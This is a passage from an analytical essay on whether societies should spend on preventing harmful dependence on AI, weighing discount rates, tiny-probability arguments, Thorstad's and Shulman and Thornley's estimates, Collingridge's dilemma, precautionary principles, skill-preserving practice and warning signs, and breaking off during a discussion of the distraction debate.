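The comparison so far gives a death in a hundred years the same weight as a death tomorrow. Economists usually give later costs and benefits less weight, which they call discounting. At a discount rate of r a year, a harm t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of its size. A harm a century away therefore counts for about 37 percent of its size at a 1 percent rate and about 5 percent at a 3 percent rate.

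Such rates can reverse the ranking. If the catastrophe would come in a century, the programme's 80,000 lives count as about 30,000 at 1 percent, about 4,000 at 3 percent and about 90 at 7 percent, while the bed nets still save 20,000. According to Shulman and Thornley, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2 and 3 percent, and the office that oversees federal regulation tells agencies to use 3 and 7 percent.

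A discount rate can combine several reasons for giving the future less weight, and not all of them apply to deaths. Growing wealth is a good reason to discount money, because if incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people in a century will be about seven times as rich as people today, and an extra dollar will matter less to them. But being richer doesn't make death a smaller loss. A collapse would also leave its survivors poorer than people are now, so a sack of grain would be worth more to them, and the adjustment for wealth would have to raise its value instead of lowering it.

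Uncertainty is also a good reason to discount future benefits. In his 2006 review of climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1 percent chance each year that humanity would die out. That makes a chance of about 10 percent over a century that nobody will be left to benefit from a programme, so the benefits expected a century from now should be reduced by about 10 percent. If the estimated chance of the catastrophe already allows for this, subtracting it again would be a mistake.

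*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on how much weight the far future deserves, mentions that another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought Stern's figure at least ten times too high. The choice of rate makes little difference to humanity's chance of survival over a century, but over 10,000 years that chance is 0.005 percent at Stern's rate and 37 percent at a tenth of it. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives 18 percent. That equals a yearly risk of 0.017 percent, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

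The most disputed reason for giving a later harm less weight is simply that it comes later, a view called "pure time preference". At 1 percent a year, one death now would count for as much as 440 million deaths in 2,000 years, so a Roman official would have been right to save one Roman even if 400 million people alive today died as a result. The economist Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later, and the delay does not make the child's injury any less painful.

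Defenders of pure time preference reply that people may care more about themselves and their children than about distant strangers. The economist Kenneth Arrow added that a generation with no such preference might have to save an unreasonable share of its income for its descendants. Both points plausibly limit how much people must sacrifice, but they don't justify reducing the weight given to future people by the same percentage every year, since someone born in 2300 is hardly more of a stranger to us than someone born in 2200.

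For a catastrophe that kills people, then, the discount rate should be close to the yearly chance that the benefit never arrives, and far below 3 percent. Money invested at 3 percent a year grows more than fourfold in fifty years, which may be a reason to spend it later but doesn't make later deaths matter less.

### When tiny chances take over

If high estimates can decide a choice, someone might exploit this by naming a high enough stake. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal a deal instead. Pascal's wallet contains ten livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that this is true. His expected gain is 100 happy days minus the one he gives up, so he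 hands over the wallet.

Pascal had refused the mugger's earlier offer of 2,000 times the money in his wallet, replying that such a large repayment was much less likely than a small one. This is a sensible defence, because larger promises don't become more attractive if their probability falls as fast as they grow. It fails once Pascal accepts a fixed probability that the mugger can deliver any amount of happiness. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks only for a pint of beer and, instead of magic, relies on plausible claims about humanity's long-term future, which almost any everyday action has an infinitesimal chance of affecting.

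Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for the view that any chance of success, however small, can be better than a certain good if the possible gain is large enough. Most people find this conclusion absurd. In Wilkinson's example, a fanatic would fund research that has a minute chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the distant future, rather than spend $2,000 on bed nets that would certainly save one life.

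The best-known argument for this view uses a series of small steps. Kosonen retells a story in which the devil offers someone with a year to live a 99.9 percent chance of ten happy years, and immediate death otherwise. The devil then repeatedly offers ten times as many years in exchange for reducing the chance of getting them to 99.9 percent of what it was. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of living is less than one in 10²¹, for a prize of 10^50,000 years. Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to say that at some point a prize ten times as large, or even a billion times as large, can't make up for losing a thousandth of the chance.

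One way to keep small chances of huge payoffs from dominating the calculation is to cap how good an outcome can be, so that additional happy lives eventually add almost nothing. Wilkinson objects that the total would include everyone who has ever lived. A donor's choice between bed nets and research could then depend on how many people had good lives in ancient Egypt, even though she can't affect them.

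In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. It is difficult to decide where the cut-off should be. According to the EA Forum's *Summary: tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day, which most people of that age ignore. His contemporary Condorcet suggested one in 144,768. Monton considers the cut-off "subjective within reason".

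The programme in the worked comparison has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, so Buffon would ignore it but Condorcet would not. Judging each programme separately also seems wrong, because a hundred like it, each negligible by Buffon's rule, could remove the entire 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe if their effects added up. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring very small probabilities would not refute longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally.

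Monton also argues, as Wilkinson reports, that people live only once and make too few decisions for rare successes to average out. This is persuasive for a single person's gambles. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on countless decisions by many people, and even rare successes will occur among them. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, likewise argues that nearly everyone would prefer a consistent policy of maximising expected value if they considered a long series of choices together. A government that funds thousands of safety measures can reasonably think this way about chances of one in 100,000, but humanity as a whole makes too few decisions to expect a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ to succeed even once.

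Fanatics face difficulties too. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, creating two happy lives if this takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. The expected number of lives is infinite, so a fanatic prefers this game to any finite result. Now suppose she has a slightly better game, which creates one extra life in every case. Kosonen explains that once the fanatic learns the result, which must be finite, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a play of the original game. Because she foresees this, she will pay $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, and so pays for something she could have kept for free. But the example requires infinitely many possible results, and it is unclear whether it has any bearing on ordinary choices.

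Philosophers still disagree. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism and remain consistent. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that some arguments for fanaticism defeat only the less plausible moderate views, and that the others also raise problems for fanaticism.

The dispute has limited bearing on dependence, because a 0.1 percent chance is not tiny by any of these standards. People routinely guard against much smaller chances. American drivers wear seat belts on ten-mile trips that carry roughly a one in eight million chance of death. The main difficulty is how little anyone knows about the chance that dependence causes permanent loss. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to assign definite probabilities to very unlikely outcomes, and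 that this can justify rounding them down to zero. No existing study of dependence could distinguish a one in a million chance of permanent loss from a one in a billion chance. An argument that depends on that distinction, and offsets the tiny chance by counting trillions of future people, is too weak to set priorities.

### How much the future adds

The worked comparison counted only the eight billion people who would die. Many philosophers would also count the people who would then never be born. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years. By that estimate, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives.

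Thorstad argues that such estimates are far too high because humanity faces new risks every century. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep existential risk below about two in a million per century. Many of the people most concerned about this risk put it at 15 to 20 percent for this century alone. Thorstad adds that population models give a significant chance of far fewer future people than Bostrom assumed.

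A simple model in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* leads to a surprising result. Let v be the value of a century of human life, and r the chance of extinction in each century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect a total value of v/r, counting this century. That is five centuries' worth if r is 20 percent and a thousand centuries' worth if r is 0.1 percent. A programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

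f × r × (v/r) = f × v

The value of reducing the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how large the risk is. Reducing a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth no more than reducing a 2 percent risk by a tenth, because humanity has less of a future to save in the more dangerous world. Either reduction is worth a tenth of a century of human life, which is an enormous benefit but not an astronomical one.

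If a programme deals with only one danger among many, the others reduce its value. In the worked comparison, the programme raises the chance of survival by one in 100,000. This is worth about a year of life for everyone on Earth if the total risk is 0.1 percent per century, but less than two days if the total risk is 20 percent.

Thorstad applies this correction to an influential estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. One version put its cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Including a 20 percent background risk raises this to between $7,100 and $20,000, and assuming the programme reduces risk only in this century raises it to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best health charities save a year of life for about $100. With a background risk of 1 percent instead of 20 percent, the final range is $1,800 to $5,000, so the result depends heavily on the background risk, which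 nobody knows.

The main way to restore a very high value is to suppose that the risk is unusually high now and will later fall. If r is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later century, a programme is worth 200 times as much as in the simple model. Thorstad finds little evidence for such a fall, but supporters can reply that they don't need to be sure of it. If the fall has a 5 percent chance of happening, and r otherwise stays at 20 percent, the programme is still worth about eleven times as much. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

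Thorstad's criticism is strong against anyone who multiplies a small reduction in risk by the largest imaginable population, but weaker against a modest allowance for the future, because nobody can rule out that humanity will become much safer. His models also cover only extinction, so they omit permanent rule by whoever controls the AI, which people would survive. None of his corrections reduces the value of the eight billion lives in the worked comparison.

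### Counting people who are alive now

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments have ample reason to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for this century, which are 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade. Since they define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

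They then propose a ten-year programme for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They assume the programme would cut the risk of a global catastrophe that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value such savings by how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure of $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 percent for ten years, it is still $646 billion. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

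This is a useful reply to the claim that only longtermists have reason to worry about catastrophes. But the result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but do not measure. The programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, and at 0.01 points it would return only $65 billion on its $400 billion cost.

Their argument applies only partly to dependence on AI. A country that lost its capable epidemiologists might mishandle a pandemic within twenty years, when most of today's population would still be alive. But a catastrophe in a hundred years would kill hardly anyone now living. For that later catastrophe, the argument has to count the next few generations, though still not trillions of future people.

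Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make a programme the best use of the money. A charity that can save a life for $5,000 has a much stricter standard than a government that will pay $7 million. About 3,300 of the 80,000 lives in the worked comparison would be American. At $7 million each they are worth $23 billion, which would justify the US government spending $100 million on the programme many times over. If the catastrophe is a century away, the benefit is still $1.2 billion at a 3 percent discount rate, but only about $27 million at 7 percent.

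Some measures would mainly help people after a catastrophe, such as refuges stocked for rebuilding civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend as much on these as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, this would come to $1.65 billion a year. The money could also pay for printed manuals and small groups of people who practise essential trades without AI.

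### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often choose between problems by asking how important each one is, how tractable it is (how much progress extra effort would bring) and how neglected it is. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt expressed the test as a product of three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved per percent more resources) × (percent more resources per extra dollar)

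The product is the value of one more dollar, so the test estimates the same quantity as the worked comparison. The figures in the following example are all guesses. With eight million expected deaths, solving 1 percent of the problem saves 80,000 lives. If the world now spends $500 million a year on preventing dangerous dependence, and 20 percent more money would solve another 1 percent of the problem, then an extra $100 million saves 80,000 lives, at $1,250 each.

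Importance is the hardest factor to estimate, because it depends on whether erosion leads to a catastrophe and whether that catastrophe is permanent. Counting deaths can also underestimate it. If a small group used AI to rule the world for ever, few people might die, yet humanity could lose most of what makes its future valuable. If dependence is only a risk factor, the estimate should include just the risk it adds, which AI's help in preventing disasters could outweigh.

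There is better evidence that the problem is tractable, at least in its early stages. In Bastani and colleagues' school trial, instructing the chatbot to give hints was enough to remove the detectable harm, and changing a chatbot's instructions costs very little. STOC changed its rules for authors within one conference cycle. But these measures protect individual skills and one research community, and nobody has tested how much they reduce the chance of a worldwide collapse.

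How neglected the problem is depends on which spending one counts. Shulman and Thornley put the world's spending on preventing an AI catastrophe at under $100 million a year, but their figure rests on a 2020 estimate that predates ChatGPT. Governments spend trillions of dollars a year on education, much of which helps people keep the skills they would need without AI. Another $100 million would be negligible against that total. Far less money seems to go to finding out which skills a society is losing and how quickly it could relearn them, so a modest sum might make a difference there. Counting only spending on that research makes the work look more neglected, but the research covers less of the problem, so anyone who counts this way also has to lower the estimate of importance.

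With these guesses, work on dependence as a whole could rank far above or far below bed nets. Particular measures are easier to assess, because some would be worth funding even if no catastrophe came. A health service that keeps people who can run and interpret large trials is better prepared for a failure of its AI, and its patients benefit in the meantime. The RECOVERY trial established the value of the steroid dexamethasone, which NHS England estimated in 2021 had already saved about a million lives worldwide.

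## Acting early or waiting to learn more

A health service could pay for such safeguards now, or wait until it knows more about how dependence on AI affects its doctors. Waiting could save money, because the evidence is thin and the safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary. But in the meantime the doctors who could teach unaided diagnosis will retire, and a hospital that has reorganised around AI will find it harder to change back.

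### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, making it hard to change. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

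Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Some scientists soon warned that it might poison the public, but nobody could measure the damage. By the time researchers could measure it, half a century later, refineries and engines depended on lead. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

Knowledge can also come late because too few people control the research. Genus and Stirling (2018) recall in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that one authority dominated the study of lead from the 1930s, and that his findings resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Something similar could happen with AI, since much of the best data on how people use chatbots belongs to the companies that sell them.

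Societies have often done better than the dilemma suggests. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, they manage risks well when a new technology causes a familiar kind of harm, as when a new factory emits a known pollutant. They have also managed nuclear power and aviation well, although engineers can't foresee every accident. A fairly small number of competent organisations run these systems, almost everyone accepts the need for strict safety rules, and regulators can require several layers of protection.

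Dependence on AI causes harm in a fairly familiar way, because psychologists have known for decades that people who supervise machines get out of practice. But the second advantage exists only in places like hospitals and cockpits. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, which are especially hard to regulate. The same chatbot can draft a love letter and a diagnosis, so a rule about chatbots in general would cover too much or too little.

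Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, to keep several options open, and to choose many small units over a few large ones. He warned of a "hedging circle", in which energy planners build power stations for the demand they expect, and consumers then use the extra power. A hospital could enter a similar circle if AI made diagnosis faster and the hospital booked so many more patients that it had no time to train anyone without AI.

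His preference for small, reversible steps works less well against a diffuse risk. If one of a hundred hospitals stops unaided training and later reverses the decision, it can reasonably expect to hire teachers from the others, but that is no longer possible once all hundred have stopped.

### How irreversible harm changes the sum

Suppose that protecting against a danger costs 10 now. If people wait, they will learn for free whether the danger is real, but dealing with a real one will then cost 40. Let p be the chance that it is real. Acting now is cheaper on average if

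10 < 40p

which means that p must be above 25 percent. At 10 percent, waiting costs only 4 on average, so it is the better choice.

Now suppose that, if the danger is real, there is a 20 percent chance that people will find out too late to stop it and will lose 1,000. Acting now is then cheaper if

10 < p × (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 232p

and the threshold falls to about 4 percent. The danger is no more likely than before, but people have more to lose by waiting. The size of this effect depends heavily on the chance of being too late. If that is 1 percent instead of 20, the threshold is about 20 percent, hardly lower than it was at first. Someone who thinks people could nearly always relearn what they had lost therefore has much less reason to hurry.

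The economic theory behind such calculations goes back to two papers from 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and one by Claude Henry. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will later value it. A developer can always build next year, but can't restore the wilderness. Keeping the land wild therefore has an extra benefit, called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision.

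A health service considering whether to close a programme that teaches diagnosis without AI faces a similar choice. Suppose closure would save 30 million pounds, 10 million of it in the first ten years. Suppose also that there is a 40 percent chance the AI is less reliable than it seems, in which case closure would eventually do 60 million pounds' worth of harm because nobody could restart the programme. Closing it now gains 6 million pounds on average (30 − 0.4 × 60), so closure looks sensible.

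But if the service will know in ten years whether the AI is reliable, it can keep the programme until then and close it only if the AI proves reliable. It gives up the first 10 million but has a 60 percent chance of saving the other 20 million, which is worth 12 million on average, twice as much as closing now. The whole 12 million is quasi-option value, because waiting would be worth nothing without the new evidence. Closing the programme in ten years would then lose 4 million on average, so the service would do better never to close it.

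This reasoning assumes that the evidence will arrive whatever the health service does. Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value* and points out that Arrow and Fisher's result depends on it. But people may only be able to learn how training with AI affects doctors by letting some doctors train with it. The health service could close the programme in two of its twenty regions and compare the results, which would produce the evidence and leave enough teachers to reverse the decision.

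### Rules that are hard to undo

Acting early can be irreversible too. Suppose that protection still costs 10, but takes the form of a law. If the danger turns out not to be real, there is a 20 percent chance that the law stays in force anyway and destroys benefits worth 1,000. With the same 20 percent chance of being too late as before, acting now is better only if

10 + 200 × (1 − p) < 232p

The threshold is now about 49 percent, up from 4 percent. Someone who counts only the irreversible harm of waiting, or only the irreversible harm of regulating, can therefore reach almost any conclusion they want.

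Germany's nuclear phase-out is an example of the second kind of harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government closed eight reactors and set dates for closing the rest. Coal-fired power stations replaced much of the electricity, and in 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. When Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run only until April 2023. The reactors had little usable fuel left, and the government chose not to order more.

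Lawmakers can reduce this danger by passing a law that expires after a few years unless they renew it. If the expiry date cuts the chance that a useless law survives from 20 percent to 1 percent, the threshold in the example falls from 49 percent to about 8 percent. But expiry dates give companies a regular opportunity to lobby against good laws.

### A precautionary principle that permits something

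These thresholds are useful only to someone who can roughly estimate how likely the danger is. Many governments have adopted some form of precautionary principle for cases where nobody can. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option. If any possible catastrophe is reason enough to stop an activity, a government can neither allow nuclear power, because a reactor might melt down, nor ban it, because people would burn more coal. Hospitals likewise could not use diagnostic AI, because it might erode doctors' skill, or do without it, because cancers might go undetected. Sunstein thought people miss the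 contradiction because they look at only one of the dangers.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under four conditions. People must have no reliable way to assign probabilities, some of the options must have unacceptable outcomes, the feared outcomes must be realistic, and people must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. A general halt to AI clearly fails the last condition, because people care a great deal about new drugs and earlier diagnoses. Keeping a reserve of doctors who can work without AI meets it more easily, because little is lost if the other doctors can go on using AI.

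Daniel Steel's 2015 version of the precautionary principle requires consistency: a government decides how severe a harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it, to justify a precaution, then applies the same standard to harms the precaution might cause. Suppose it decides that a plausible mechanism for many deaths is enough. A ban on diagnostic AI would fail, because undetected cancers are also a plausible mechanism for many deaths. Requiring some training without AI would pass, because it is hard to see how that could kill many people. Among the precautions that pass, Steel prefers the least burdensome.

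This answers Sunstein well, although a lot depends on how much evidence is required. If a plausible story is enough, governments will have to guard against an endless list of dangers, but if they demand proof, they will act only after the last people who can teach the skills have retired. For dependence on AI, the principle supports inexpensive ways of preserving skills and gives little support to stopping the technology.

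### Making AI less accurate on purpose

The most drastic proposal comes from the knowledge-collapse model. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, when effort is elastic enough for a trap to exist, the best long-run policy is a temporary moratorium on AI's personal advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The regulator would enforce the cap by adding random noise to the advice. If τ is the precision of the AI's advice and κ that of the noise, users receive advice with a precision of

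1 / (1/τ + 1/κ)

so noise as precise as the advice itself halves its precision.

The moratorium is meant to raise shared knowledge back above the tipping point. In the earlier invented example, a cap that holds k at 24 keeps shared knowledge at a healthy 6, but only if the stock starts above 4. If it has already sunk to 3, the cap alone comes too late. Without AI, k is 16 and the tipping point is 2, so the stock grows from 3 to 4.1 in four periods, and the regulator can then allow AI back under the cap. A society that still has plenty of shared knowledge can skip the moratorium.

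Acemoglu and colleagues do not count the harm done during the moratorium. They judge each policy by average welfare over an unlimited future, in which any temporary loss disappears. A four-year moratorium and a four-hundred-year one therefore get the same score, even though patients would receive worse treatment for as long as either lasted. The cap has a similar problem, because a doctor would have to accept deliberately less precise advice about her current patient to preserve knowledge for later ones.

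Kallel and El Louadi consider the cap politically infeasible. No company wants to make its product worse, and one that did so alone would lose customers to competitors. An international agreement would have to define accuracy, which differs from task to task, and governments could hardly check whether other countries were complying. Kallel and El Louadi concede that individual professions could adopt a milder measure, since several already restrict how people may give advice. Regulators could also require warnings like those on medicines.

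In the model, a cap makes people better off in ordinary ways, so the argument for it doesn't depend on any existential risk. It does depend on how strongly people's effort responds to rewards, which nobody has measured. Until someone does, the possible benefit doesn't justify harm that is certain for present patients. A chatbot that gives students hints instead of answers achieves part of the same purpose without giving anyone false information.

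### Paying people to pool and check knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi would rather encourage better sharing, because a country or profession can begin alone and no company has to damage its product. Better sharing also always helps in the model. They want more support for open repositories, professional bodies and universities that check what people contribute. They also suggest rewarding contributors, for example by giving free AI access to people who supply data or corrections.

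Such rewards could backfire if they paid for quantity. AI makes it easy to produce many plausible corrections, and the people who check them are already short of time, as arXiv's moderators found. Paying checkers would probably do more good. Each country is also tempted to let others pay, because published knowledge crosses borders. Kallel and El Louadi warn that a country that does so may lose the ability to use the knowledge it imports.

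This work would be worth funding even if the existential risk were zero. Doctors need reliable summaries of clinical trials now, and the institutions that produce them are fragile. In 2023, Britain's main public funder of health research ended its core funding for the British groups of Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence.

### Practising without AI

Required practice maintains skills directly. It also removes the trap in the knowledge-collapse model if it pushes the elasticity of effort below the critical value of 4. Acemoglu and colleagues note that minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic, because doctors have to learn a certain amount however good the AI is. Even without the trap, a cap on AI accuracy could still help, because AI past a certain accuracy leaves people worse off in the long run.

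In medicine, doctors can practice working without AI with little risk to patients. A radiologist can write down her own reading of a scan before she sees the AI's, so that each patient still gets both. If this takes two extra minutes per scan, and she does it for all 50 scans on one working day in ten, she spends 100 minutes on it in every ten eight-hour days, or about 2 percent of her time. She may try less hard if she knows the AI will catch her mistakes, so her department should tell her how often she was wrong. The method works less well for colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice.

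Aviation already has rules of this kind. In the United States, a pilot who wants to carry passengers must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Airlines can rehearse rare emergencies in simulators, which cost money but put no passengers at risk. But simulator sessions prepare pilots less well for surprise, because they know something is about to go wrong. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes much of aviation's safety to precautions that are built into equipment and routines, so they don't rely on each person remembering to be careful.

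Schools can give supervised tests without AI and let pupils use it at other times. This takes teachers' time, and it could waste pupils' time if schools insisted that they master tasks machines do reliably. A sensible school would test the skills people need to notice mistakes, such as estimating a result or finding the weak step in an argument.

All three kinds of practice would be worth having even if there were no existential risk, because software fails, AI makes mistakes and pupils who only copy answers learn less. These reasons do not support keeping every old skill. Paying people to plan food deliveries by hand, for example, would be hard to justify if the only likely failures lasted a few hours. The case for it depends on the risk of a long outage, a disaster that may never happen.

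### What Anthropic asks of Claude

AI companies can also try to make their products less likely to create dependence. Anthropic trains its general-purpose models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character it wants them to have. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude should write it for them. If they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account.

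Askell and colleagues also want Claude to favour people thinking for themselves over relying on it. They compare healthy dependence to trusting a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is reasonable as long as people would trust the source less if it became less reliable. Because Claude talks to so many people at once, they ask it not to encourage excessive dependence or make everyone's views alike.

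This approach has few drawbacks, although it will annoy some users who want an answer and get a lesson. Askell and colleagues tell Claude in its constitution not to lecture people, and they admit that Claude's behaviour may fall short of what they describe. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that Anthropic reveals little about how it uses the constitution in training. He also thinks it avoids saying what Claude should do if loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with building trust.

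The reflection test has a deeper weakness, because in the knowledge-collapse model every user could correctly conclude, after careful thought, that their reliance benefits them and still help destroy the shared stock of knowledge. Claude's wider duty to society covers this problem in principle, but a single conversation doesn't show how many other people have stopped sharing what they know. The instructions are worth having even if there is no existential risk, since they may help individual learners. To find out whether they do, Anthropic would have to test users later, without Claude's help.

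### Warning signs

If people can see trouble coming, they can safely put off the more expensive measures. The table lists some signs that researchers could measure. The warning times are rough estimates that assume forty-year careers.

| What to measure | How much warning it might give | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, case reports and solutions that people share publicly | A fall shows within months, perhaps decades before decisions suffer badly | People may be sharing privately instead |
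| How well each year's new specialists do without AI | About twenty years before half the profession lacks the skill | A trend takes several years to confirm |
| The ages of people who can teach a skill without AI | Ten years or more before most of them retire | It doesn't show how well they teach |
| Mistakes that different AI systems have in common | Months, if testers check each new model | Testers need cases with known answers |
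| How much work continues when a hospital turns its AI off for a day | Only the time until the next real outage | A short drill can't imitate a long outage |
| Whether an institution can still overrule or replace its AI | Unknown | A rule on paper may not work in practice |

Changes in public sharing are the quickest signal, and they appeared on Stack Overflow within months of ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi suggest watching for a lasting gap between how much people produce privately and how much they share, and counting people who share less separately from those who stop altogether.

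The invented example suggests how long people might have to act. If AI raises k to 26 while the stock of knowledge is at 6, a cap that returns k to 24 can reverse the decline for about the first 32 periods, by which time a third of the stock is gone. After that, only a moratorium followed by a cap will work, and after roughly 50 periods even a moratorium fails. The less disruptive remedy therefore stops working first, but nobody knows whether a period is a month or a decade.

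Testing new specialists would reveal a decline in skill sooner than testing the whole profession, because doctors who trained before AI can keep the average up for decades. Researchers would need to test about 400 new doctors from each of two years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the effect in the largest of Liu and colleagues' experiments. Radiologists who record their own readings before seeing the AI's would supply such data in their ordinary work.

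The last sign in the table matters most for existential risk, because a permanent loss would probably require someone with the power to prevent recovery. A ministry could test whether it is able to switch by running one department for a month with a different company's AI, or with none. If the test failed, officials would find out while they still had the authority to respond.

Twenty years of warning also leaves less time to act than it seems. If doctors need five years to be sure of a decline and ten to train new teachers, they have five years left to agree on a remedy and pay for it. A medical college could save some of that time by deciding in advance to make every trainee do more work without AI if new specialists' unaided scores fall by a set amount two years in a row.

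## Whether attention to distant risks comes at the expense of present harms

A health service that tests its new doctors every year for signs of lost skill has slightly less money for patients whom faulty software is harming today. Some critics think talk of existential risk has the same effect on a much larger scale, diverting attention, money and legislation from people whom AI already harms. Their opponents think society neglects existential risk, which they consider the larger danger.

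### The charge of distraction

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and heads of AI companies signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Two weeks earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) had responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings by urging people to "focus our attention on problems of today". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued against the statement that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that company leaders who really feared their next systems should shut down their data centres. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks extinction may be close. But someone who expects the danger in several decades can keep today's systems running and still want to prepare, without contradicting themselves.

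*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from the same summer, argued that such talk does harm in two ways. Stories about all-powerful machines encourage countries to race each other to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

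*Nature and the machines* calls the editorial "a serious failure of judgement" because Nature did not consider the consequences of being wrong. If people worry about extinction needlessly, they waste time and money, but if they wrongly ignore it, everyone may die. The title of another reply, *Big bang, low bar*, sums up the principle that the larger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should demand before they take it seriously. This is a good reason to study a danger but a weaker reason to spend heavily on it, because mistaken spending also harms the people the money could have helped.

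The British House of Lords largely sided with Nature. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords found fears for human existence exaggerated and said these fears must not distract policymakers, but did not rule out catastrophe. The article also objects that neither camp pays enough attention to poorer countries such as Kenya, where organised misinformation caused harm before chatbots existed.

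The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is partly a claim about cause and effect, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests it as one. Investment in AI rose as people began to talk about extinction, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, and investment need not take anything away from work on present harms. The paper finds more merit in the complaint about executives, since those who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well draw attention away from current harms.

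### What headlines do to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about existential risks, another's about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. All participants then rated what AI might do.

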